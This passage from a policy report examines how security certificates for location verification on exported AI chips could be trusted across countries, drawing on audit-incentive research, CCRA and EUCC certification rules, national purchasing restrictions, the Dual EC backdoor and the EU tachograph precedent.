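- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting a pollution limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. The change is easy to see in the readings for particulates (soot and dust). Auditors who wanted to protect a plant without attracting attention tended to report figures just below the limit:

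| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Even under the new rules, the auditors reported far more of these convenient readings than the repeat visits found. But audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot explain the improvement. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

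The researchers tested the rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the rules depend on one another. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with repeat visits, and random assignment will not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

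Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and there are good reasons not to apply the 80% figure to chip laboratories. Gujarat's board gave the audit reports little more than a formal review because it already thought them unreliable, whereas certification bodies read laboratory reports and send back questions. There is also no evidence that security laboratories charge less than an honest evaluation costs.

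Chip evaluations differ from chimney emissions tests most in what can be checked. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers. In an evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, the laboratory searches for attacks that may not exist. If a second laboratory finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been lazy or just unlucky, and if neither finds anything, both may have been lazy. Repeat checks would therefore work best on routine tests, such as whether the chip rejects old firmware or how quickly it can sign a reply.

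Two findings from Gujarat do apply to laboratories paid by vendors. The threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest, and the same audit firms became more honest when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them.

### Private certification bodies and the CCRA mark

The CCRA's main safeguard against laboratories favouring the vendors that pay them is the certification body that reviews each laboratory's work. The arrangement was designed around one such body per country, which a government agency runs or supervises. An agreement between ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, and Germany on shorter, fixed-time evaluations is stricter and admits only government organisations that operate as certification bodies. Officials do not depend on the vendor for future business, although the tachograph case shows that they can have other reasons to avoid a confrontation.

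The EUCC opened the job of issuing certificates to private companies, and a country can have several issuers. France's agency now issues certificates under the EUCC, but Sweden has left the work to private bodies. This created a problem for the CCRA, whose members had agreed to trust one another's governments. Its management committee responded with a co-existence procedure dated 19 March 2025.

CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) explains how Sweden applies it. CSEC, the former national certification body, no longer issues certificates but decides which private ones may carry the CCRA mark:

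1. **Licensing.** CSEC examines the private certification body and the laboratory, including their staff, working methods, security and a pilot certification. This is in addition to the accreditation that European law requires.
2. **Review at application.** The certification body submits a draft security target and an evaluation plan. CSEC decides whether the work may proceed under the CCRA.
3. **Review at the end.** CSEC reads the laboratory's full technical report and the certification report, and checks that the certification body has closed every open problem. If CSEC is satisfied, it approves the mark and publishes the certificate on the CCRA's website.

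The private bodies that CSEC licenses must also take part in the CCRA's periodic assessments, which may include at least one certificate from each body.

This procedure puts a government review between the vendor-paid laboratory and the foreign state that relies on the certificate, but it has some gaps. CSEC can do its whole review at the end, or even after the EUCC certificate has been issued. By then the evaluators have finished their attacks, and improving the security target is expensive. If CSEC finds a problem and refuses the CCRA mark, which endorses the certificate for use outside the EU, the accelerator's EUCC certificate remains valid throughout the EU. The mark is also voluntary, so a vendor that expects problems can choose not to apply. Commerce should ask for the CCRA mark, and for a review at both stages.

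The main argument for private bodies is capacity. A government agency with a fixed budget cannot easily hire reviewers when demand rises, as the two-year waits at the CMVP showed. Sweden's scheme certified only 11 products in 2024. Private bodies can hire when orders arrive and offer higher salaries. Delay is also a security problem, because vendors may ship uncertified chips while they wait.

The testing company atsec shows both sides of the argument. Its *One Year of EUCC* reports that the company's new certification body already has several certifications in progress. atsec also has experience from more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. But the certification body has approved two laboratories from the same group and will work with both. A reviewer at the certification body who sends back a report from one of these laboratories would delay a sister company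 and annoy a customer they share.

EU law does not seem to forbid such closeness between evaluator and certifier. A recital in the EUCC regulation, on EUR-Lex, refers to cases where the same body does both jobs. Accreditation rules are supposed to protect a certification body's impartiality, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists a December 2024 amendment that introduced a new document on accrediting these bodies. These protections may work well, but they are too new for there to be much evidence. atsec's certification body cannot currently certify a root of trust at AVA_VAN.5, because it is authorised only up to AVA_VAN.4.

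Government review of every certificate would reduce the conflict of interest, but it could bring back the queue. The process can move only as fast as CSEC's staff can read each technical report closely, and if they skim the reports, other states are really accepting the private body's judgement. For accelerators, a sensible compromise would be to read everything on the root of trust and only sample the firmware updates.

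### A market with two or three customers

A laboratory that specialised in AI accelerators would have very few customers, and Nvidia would probably be the largest by far. In the earlier example, if Nvidia provided half of the laboratory's future profit, the chance of losing the licence would have to exceed 15.5% to deter leniency. A chance that high seems implausible if authorities almost never revoke licences. Limiting how long a laboratory may work for one vendor would not help much, because a laboratory that had to stop working for Nvidia would have few other customers.

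Anderson and Fuloria's remedy is to let the buyers who bear the losses drive certification. They were writing about industrial control systems, where a plant's owner bears the loss if a saboteur gets in, and they argued against regulating the certifiers. (ABB, which makes such systems, funded Fuloria's research.) This remedy does not suit location verification, because the data-centre operator that buys an accelerator loses nothing if the location check is weak, and might even be the smuggler. The export authority relies on the check, so it should choose the laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues point out that as early as 1970, a report for the US Department of Defense recommended that experts acting for the responsible authority should test computer systems that handle classified information.

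Commerce and its partners could charge vendors a levy on each accelerator they export, use the money to pay fixed evaluation fees, and assign each job to a laboratory from an approved panel. Vendors would still fund the evaluations, but they could no longer reward a lenient laboratory or punish a strict one. In the example, the gain from dropping the matter would fall from $3.1 million to $100,000, which is the cost of the work.

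Vendors would object to sharing design secrets with a laboratory they had not chosen, and a new laboratory would need time to learn the design. To address this, the authority could let each vendor veto one laboratory on the panel, and assign the same laboratory for a whole generation of the root of trust. The authority would have to make the assignment early in development, or the vendor would lose the time it saves by involving evaluators before launch.

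Assignment would not stop a laboratory from saving effort, so somebody would still need to check its work. Gujarat's 20% rate would be too low in such a small market. If laboratories carried out four evaluations a year and each had a 20% chance of a repeat check, about 41% of years (0.8⁴) would have no check. It would be better to repeat part of every evaluation of a root of trust and sample only the firmware updates.

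A certification body could also give the laboratory a sample with a planted flaw, such as firmware that leaks part of the key through its response times, and see whether the evaluators report it. This tests the laboratory's search for attacks more directly than a repeat evaluation does, because the certification body knows the flaw is there. However, the vendor would probably have to help build the sample and might warn the laboratory.

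Outsiders could also check the laboratories' work. The researchers who broke the payment terminals proposed rewards for anyone who finds a flaw in an evaluated product, $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification bodies that oversee the laboratories would pay, so they would lose money when a laboratory was careless. The reward for an attack on an accelerator's signing key would have to be much larger, because a smuggling network might pay millions for one that works.

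## How states behave when a foreign certificate touches national security

A government can accept that a foreign laboratory did careful, honest work and still refuse to rely on its certificate. The CCRA lets members do this when recognition would conflict with their own law, or when a product will protect classified information. Members that want to keep control often do so more simply, by writing rules about what their own agencies may buy.

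### Purchasing rules in four countries

The American rule is CNSSP 11, a policy last revised in February 2025. It applies to national security systems, which include classified networks and also unclassified systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Agencies that buy commercial products for these systems must choose from a list kept by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American Common Criteria scheme, which the NSA runs. The Pentagon inspector general's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) describes the process.

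The NSA allows a product with a foreign certificate onto the list only if the evaluation followed a protection profile that NIAP has approved. A German EAL5 certificate based only on the vendor's own security target would not qualify, even though the CCRA commits the United States to recognising it as EAL2.

Commercial products that protect classified data must get onto another NSA list, the *CSfC Components List*. For some technologies, it requires some options in the protection profile that NIAP's list leaves optional. A product tested by a foreign laboratory must appear on NIAP's list before it can join the CSfC list.

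The CCRA's exception for classified information covers the NSA's components list and part of NIAP's. For unclassified systems, the United States relies on its purchasing policy. Neither the exception nor the policy would bind the Commerce Department when it decides what evidence an exporter must provide about a data centre in Malaysia. Commerce could therefore accept foreign certificates for location checks even if the Pentagon would not buy the same chips based on those certificates.

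A national list doesn't guarantee better scrutiny. In January 2024 the software company Ivanti disclosed serious flaws in two of its network-access products, and the US civilian cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to deal with them at once. NIAP certified both products on 23 February, 15 days after Ivanti had disclosed another flaw. The laboratory had not analysed that flaw, and NIAP's officials said they did not know about it. Both products were still on the list at the end of July 2025, and NSA officials told the inspectors that NIAP had no policy allowing it to remove them.

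DoD OIG also found that NIAP did not require laboratories to test a product's core features and did not make clear on the list which features they had tested. An accelerator could appear on such a list because a laboratory had tested its firmware updates, even if no one had tested its location function.

South Korea's restrictions cover much more of ordinary government. Since October 2014, its National Intelligence Service (NIS) has required many products that already hold Common Criteria certificates to undergo an additional domestic check before public bodies can buy them. In 2022 it exempted less sensitive institutions, such as universities and public schools. Ministries and other major institutions still had to apply the check, and they accounted for more than 90% of the public-sector market, according to the *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024), the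 annual list of complaints from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

The USTR urged Korea to "abide by its obligations as a CCRA member", but this overstates Korea's obligations because the arrangement is not legally binding. The Korean check also has a basis in domestic law, including the Electronic Government Act, so Seoul could cite the exception for national law. It could also argue that it recognises the certificate and only requires an additional check, though the vendor would still have to pay for both.

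The other American complaint was about encryption. Public bodies had to buy network equipment with NIS-validated encryption, and the USTR objected that the NIS validated only modules built on the Korean ciphers ARIA and SEED. The rest of the world mostly uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), so foreign vendors had to develop a separate product for Korea. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), the 2026 edition of the American report repeats this complaint and adds another, that in May 2025 Korea's science ministry limited bids for high-performance GPUs and cloud services to Korean companies.

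*The Korea Cryptographic Module Validation Program (KCMVP)*, a column by the law firm LAW-WIN, presents South Korea's preference for domestic ciphers as a choice for cryptographic self-reliance. That reason is plausible because North Korean hackers constantly attack the country, and the same threat would explain why its intelligence service wants to inspect what ministries run. The rules also protect Korean vendors from competition, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive matters.

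Korea has begun to relax its requirements. Its trade ministry promised close consultations after the latest American report (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*). In September a software module that includes AES passed the Korean validation programme (박, 2026, *대영에스텍 암호모듈, 국정원 'KCMVP' 통과*), so the complaint about ciphers is at least partly out of date. From the second half of 2027, public bodies will also be able to buy products with Common Criteria certificates or certified international ciphers (방, 2026, *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대*).

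The NIS is also considering a lighter check for cases where a vendor adds a function to a product the NIS has already approved. A laboratory would test only the new function and whatever it affects. The NIS plans to work out the details by mid-2027, according to 박 (2026), in *[단독] 국정원, 보안제품 중복 시험 줄인다…업계 부담 완화 기대*. If Seoul keeps to these dates, the extra check on certified products will have lasted almost thirteen years in its broad form, despite repeated pressure from Korea's most important ally.

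Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. It needed no exception to do so, because a member may stop issuing certificates and still accept those from other members. But it kept some national testing. Its National Cyber Security Centre kept a separate assurance scheme for smart meters, which are installed in the homes of people who might gain from altering them, and it evaluates the encryption products that protect British classified information.

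Germany and France recognise each other's certificates at the highest levels, but each has its own approval for products that protect its classified information. BSI grants the German approval, which is necessary even at the lowest classification, and ANSSI grants the French one. A Common Criteria certificate can supply evidence for either approval but cannot replace it. ANSSI also "qualifies" products for other sensitive government uses and for operators of critical infrastructure, after considering whether it trusts the vendor as well as the product.

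| State | Measure | Where it applies | Treaty exception or purchasing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIAP's product list | National security systems, classified or not | Purchasing rule, partly within the classified exception |
| United States | NSA's components list | Classified data | Classified exception |
| South Korea | NIS check | Most of the public sector by value | Purchasing rule under domestic law |
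| Britain | End of certificate issuing | Britain's own certification body | Neither; a change of membership status |
| Germany and France | Approval by BSI or ANSSI | Classified information | Classified exception |
| France | Qualification by ANSSI | Other sensitive uses | Purchasing rule |

An agreement on AI chips that only narrowed the treaty exceptions would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. An effective agreement would also have to cover purchasing rules, export licences and permits to operate data centres. Members might not agree to give up their extra checks, but they could at least agree to list them, explain what each adds to the certificate, and review them every few years.

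### Dual EC and the certifier's own interests

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve (a curve on which a computer can easily "multiply" a point by a number but cannot feasibly reverse the operation). The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* and replaces *s* with the *x*-coordinate of *sP*.

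Someone who sees the output should be unable to work out *s*. But suppose the people who chose the points know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so they have at most 65,536 possibilities to try before they find *sQ*. They can then calculate

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which gives them the next secret number and everything the generator produces afterwards, including encryption keys.

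Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. NIST left the method in the standard, which required modules to use the published points to get FIPS 140 validation. Several large vendors, including Microsoft and Cisco, had implementations on NIST's validated list.

In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, citing documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had put a back door in the Dual EC standard. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days and later removed it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published the secret value *d*, so the back door remains a very strong suspicion.

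The laboratories had followed their rules, and a module that correctly implements a sabotaged standard will pass. Their testing could also miss errors in implementation. In December 2013, the developers of OpenSSL, a popular encryption library, admitted that a bug in their validated module made Dual EC unusable. Neither the testers nor any customer had reported the bug, which suggests that hardly anyone had tried to use Dual EC in that module.

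The affair hurt the NSA's standing with allies more than it hurt FIPS 140. The agency proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel resisted because they suspected the NSA knew how to break them. The standards body dropped both ciphers in 2018. Vendors from many countries kept applying for FIPS 140 certificates. NIST's outside advisers concluded in 2014 that NIST should be able to assess the NSA's advice for itself and reject it if necessary.

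A host government has good reason to remember this when considering a location function. The American agencies that could certify the chip belong to a government that would benefit from access to foreign data centres. A laboratory test against an American standard would not be enough, because the standard itself might contain the weakness. The host's experts would also need to see how the designers chose each constant and protocol step, and ideally they would have had a say in writing the protection profile.

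The risk also extends to the United States. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered the operating system of its firewalls, which protected American government offices, among others. Researchers found that in 2012 the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point, which allowed whoever knew the matching *d* to decrypt customers' traffic. The change let someone else use a design that one intelligence service had probably meant to exploit.

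### China's accusation against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed to comply with American export rules for China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips; the *Chip Security Act* had been introduced two months earlier. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had confirmed that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It asked Nvidia for documents but published no technical evidence of its own.

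Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that kill switches and back doors would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys, and in which researchers found flaws.

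The accusation is weak evidence about the H20. Beijing wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, and within weeks officials were reportedly discouraging H20 purchases both for that reason and on security grounds. Nvidia, for its part, had strong commercial reasons to deny the accusation. But the dispute showed that a bill in Congress was enough to make a chip suspect abroad, before any law required a tracking function.

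Nvidia's denial that its GPUs contain a kill switch is also compatible with location verification, since software that only sends out signed replies does not give anyone remote control. A laboratory could test the denial by inspecting the code that receives commands, recording what leaves the chip, and trying to trigger a shutdown from outside. Finding nothing would be useful evidence, but it would not prove that no kill switch exists.

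China would probably not accept the result. It is not a member of the CCRA, and a certificate from an American ally would hardly reassure a government that suspects the United States. The certificate would be more useful in Malaysia, Singapore or the Gulf, where governments want American accelerators and will have heard China's accusation. These governments would be more likely to trust the certificate if their own evaluators had taken part in the tests.

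### Why Europe accepts the tachograph

Governments sometimes accept foreign certificates for a device that records where people's property goes. One example is the digital tachograph, which new trucks and coaches in the European Union have had to carry since 2006. In vehicles registered since June 2019, it also records the vehicle's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. The latest version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings.

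Under Regulation 165/2014, a tachograph manufacturer needs a security certificate, a functional certificate and proof from a European Commission laboratory that its device works with those of other manufacturers. The technical rules require a security evaluation at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. Once one member state approves the model, trucks that carry it can drive in all the others.

Tachographs are designed to resist an attacker much like a chip smuggler. A haulier owns the truck, has unlimited time alone with the device, and can make money by falsifying its records. European governments therefore already rely on one another's high-level certificates for hardware whose owner may want to cheat.

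People still cheat tachographs. Police find magnets on the sensors that measure a truck's movement, and hidden electronics that feed the tachograph false signals. Many of these tricks work outside the best-protected part of the system, as a false server position would in a location check. Newer tachographs compare the sensor's readings with satellite data to catch them. They can also authenticate signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, but the authentication service became fully operational only in July 2025, almost two years after the tachographs designed to use it became compulsory.

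States accept the device partly because it lets police in each country check trucks from all the others. Control is also shared between the Commission's research centre, which runs the top-level keys, and the individual countries, which issue the keys and cards below them. The location data stays in the vehicle or on the driver's card until someone entitled to read it does so. Police can query a passing truck by short-range radio to decide whether to stop it, but they cannot fine the driver on that basis alone, and they must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests tampering.

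The arrangement also works beyond the EU. Under a United Nations agreement on drivers' hours, countries such as Turkey, Ukraine and Russia accept digital tachographs on international journeys. Russia accepts foreign security certificates for these journeys, but for domestic haulage it requires its own type of tachograph, with a cryptographic module that its security service, the FSB, has certified.

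A location check on AI chips has little of this symmetry, because the United States would receive the information and the host would gain access to chips. An agreement could follow the tachograph model more closely by letting the host country operate the trusted servers on its territory and receive every result at the same time as the United States. It could also restrict how either government uses the data. The United States would then have to trust the host's servers, so it would probably want at least one server of its own within range to compare the results.

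### Promises between Washington and Brussels

The European Union and the United States would be natural partners for a first agreement. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), published on 21 August 2025, contains two relevant promises:

- The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It plans to work with Washington on technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". The United States will try to facilitate the exports once those requirements are in place.
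- The two sides "will commit to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity".

Both promises are weak. The negotiators did not connect them, so the statement does not commit either side to recognising certificates for AI chips. The promise on recognition is also oddly indirect, since it is only for a future commitment to negotiate.

It had produced little by the following summer. On 22 June 2026 DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, was still asking the EU and the US to launch a work programme on recognition and restart their Cyber Dialogue (*A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition*, 2026). The association lobbies for companies that want fewer tests, so it has an interest in making the matter sound urgent. But it would be unlikely to have asked for a launch if substantive talks had been going well. Neither side appears to have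 announced such talks since.

DIGITALEUROPE proposes starting with the European rules on radio equipment. A 1998 agreement allows American bodies to assess radio products for the European market, and the August 2025 statement reaffirms that this includes cybersecurity. The EU and the US could use the agreement to see whether they can rely on each other's test results, then extend the method to other products. The cybersecurity rules for radio equipment end on 11 December 2027, when the broader Cyber Resilience Act replaces them.

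This is a sensible way to begin, but even if it succeeded, it would not cover AI accelerators, because they are not radio equipment. Negotiators would still need to agree on a much harder evaluation for accelerators than connected consumer goods receive. Talks that began early in 2027 would probably not produce anything for accelerators before Commerce's first requirement took effect, assuming the June 2026 deadlines for the *Chip Security Act* survive.

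The EU is also revising the law behind the EUCC. The Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act (Cybersecurity Act 2) on 20 January 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, describes the first months of talks among member states. Member states generally welcomed faster certification and wanted a larger role in it. Several had reservations about how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers, and several asked the Council's lawyers whether the legal basis was appropriate.

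The progress report does not mention foreign certificates, which suggests that they had not become a major point of dispute. The EUCC regulation already provides for recognition agreements with countries outside the EU. The partner country must have a public authority that supervises its certification. Agreements that cover the "high" assurance level must meet stricter conditions, including a way for each side to assess the other's certification bodies. The EU can therefore negotiate with the United States without waiting for the new act.

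The part on suppliers could still affect an American accelerator. The Council of the European Union recalls that member states had earlier stressed non-technical risks, including "undue influence by third States on suppliers". They were almost certainly thinking mainly of Chinese telecoms equipment. But an American law that requires Nvidia to install a location function is also foreign state influence on a supplier, whether or not Europeans would call it undue. If relations worsened, a European government could use a rule against such influence to exclude a chip that had passed every laboratory test.

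### Is the whole subject a matter of national security?

A location function is security-sensitive wherever it runs, unlike a firewall or smartcard, which becomes sensitive when a government puts it in a sensitive place. The location function is sensitive because it is meant to enforce an export control that the United States adopted on national-security grounds. If it fails, a rival may get chips that the control was meant to deny it.

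Commerce could therefore refuse every foreign certificate without breaking the CCRA, by citing its own chip-security regulation under the arrangement's exception for national law. A host country could do the same by citing a rule on equipment that reports to foreign governments.

So the legal exception is wide enough to cover all certificates for location verification and attestation on AI chips, but governments may not want to use it that way. If the United States did, it would lose access to Europe's specialist smartcard laboratories and invite each host country to demand its own full evaluation in return.

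It would be more useful to sort the certificate's claims by who would suffer if each were false. If a smuggler can extract the signing key, or the chip can sign faster than the vendor declared, the harm is mainly to the United States. If the location function secretly copies customer data, it harms the host country and its customers. Each government could reserve the right to repeat the tests that protect its own interests and accept the certificate for everything else.

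This would still save a lot of work. In the earlier example, five governments and four firmware versions led to twenty evaluations without recognition and four with it. Suppose each of the four governments that did not issue the certificate adds its own search for undeclared functions, at 15% of the cost of a full evaluation. The total for the year is

4 × (1 + 4 × 0.15) = 6.4

full evaluations, still about two-thirds less than twenty. If the extra checks grew to 50%, the total would be 12 and much of the saving would be gone. Korea's experience suggests that an agreement should put a limit on them.

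States would find it harder to agree on who sees the evidence behind a certificate. A thorough laboratory report on a root of trust comes close to explaining how to attack it, so the United States would hesitate to send it to a host country where smugglers operate. But a host that never sees the evidence has to trust the certifier completely. Some CCRA members are also intelligence agencies, and one that learns of a flaw may want to keep it secret for its own use.

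### Joint teams, shared evidence and bilateral deals

With joint testing, a state would have less need to either accept a foreign certificate unchecked or repeat the evaluation itself. The EU already does something similar for cryptographic products that protect its more sensitive classified information. After the home country's evaluation, a qualified authority from a second member state, which had no part in designing or making the product, evaluates it again. For an AI chip, an American laboratory and evaluators from Singapore, for example, could test the same samples. The visiting evaluators could choose some of the tests, take their own measurements, and read the most sensitive parts of the report on site without taking a copy.

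Vendors would dislike letting more people see their designs, and scheduling two teams could lengthen the evaluation. A joint team would also be less independent than two separate ones, because evaluators who work together may adopt the same assumptions. The host would probably still gain more from a few weeks in the laboratory than from a certificate with no access to the evidence.

Governments that will not recognise foreign certificates could still share evidence. A laboratory could provide its test scripts, raw timing measurements and the hashes of the firmware it examined. Each country's officials would then make their own decision. However, evidence is only useful to a government with people who can judge it, and the smaller host countries may have few such people.

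Bilateral recognition would allow deeper trust between a few partners. The United States and the Netherlands, for example, could agree to recognise AVA_VAN.5 evaluations of accelerator roots of trust in full, without reopening the CCRA. The number of agreements grows quickly if every pair of countries needs its own. Connecting *n* countries takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is ten for five countries and 45 for ten. If everyone made a deal only with the United States, five countries would need just four agreements, but Malaysia and Japan would have no agreement with each other and would depend on Washington's judgement of both.

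Trade deals might provide a legal basis for mutual recognition. By April 2026 the United States had signed reciprocal trade agreements with Malaysia and Taiwan but had only announced frameworks with the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026). An annex on chip certificates could build on these agreements and frameworks, though a partner that accepted it under threat of tariffs might enforce it half-heartedly.

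### Including Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors but is outside the CCRA. The easiest way to cover its factories is for evaluators from a member country to audit how the factories handle keys and include the findings in their own report. Other members would then recognise an American, Dutch or Japanese certificate without having to take a position on Taiwan's status. Evaluators of smartcard chips already visit factories outside their own country. However, Taiwan's officials would have no formal role, and they might reasonably object to foreign agencies gathering evidence about the island's most important industry without them.

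Taiwanese laboratories could take part more directly in FIPS 140. American accreditation is open to foreign laboratories, so a laboratory in Taiwan that met the requirements could test modules and send its reports to the CMVP. No other government would have to recognise Taiwan or its certification body, because the United States and Canada would still issue the certificate.

The United States and Taiwan could also make their own arrangement, since they regularly sign agreements through their unofficial representative offices. They already accept some of each other's test reports for telecommunications equipment under an arrangement of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, where Taiwan participates as "Chinese Taipei". A similar deal could let Taiwanese auditors regularly inspect key handling at the factories, with American evaluators joining some visits. European and Southeast Asian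 governments that did not want to anger China could stay out of the deal and still use certificates that relied on its results.
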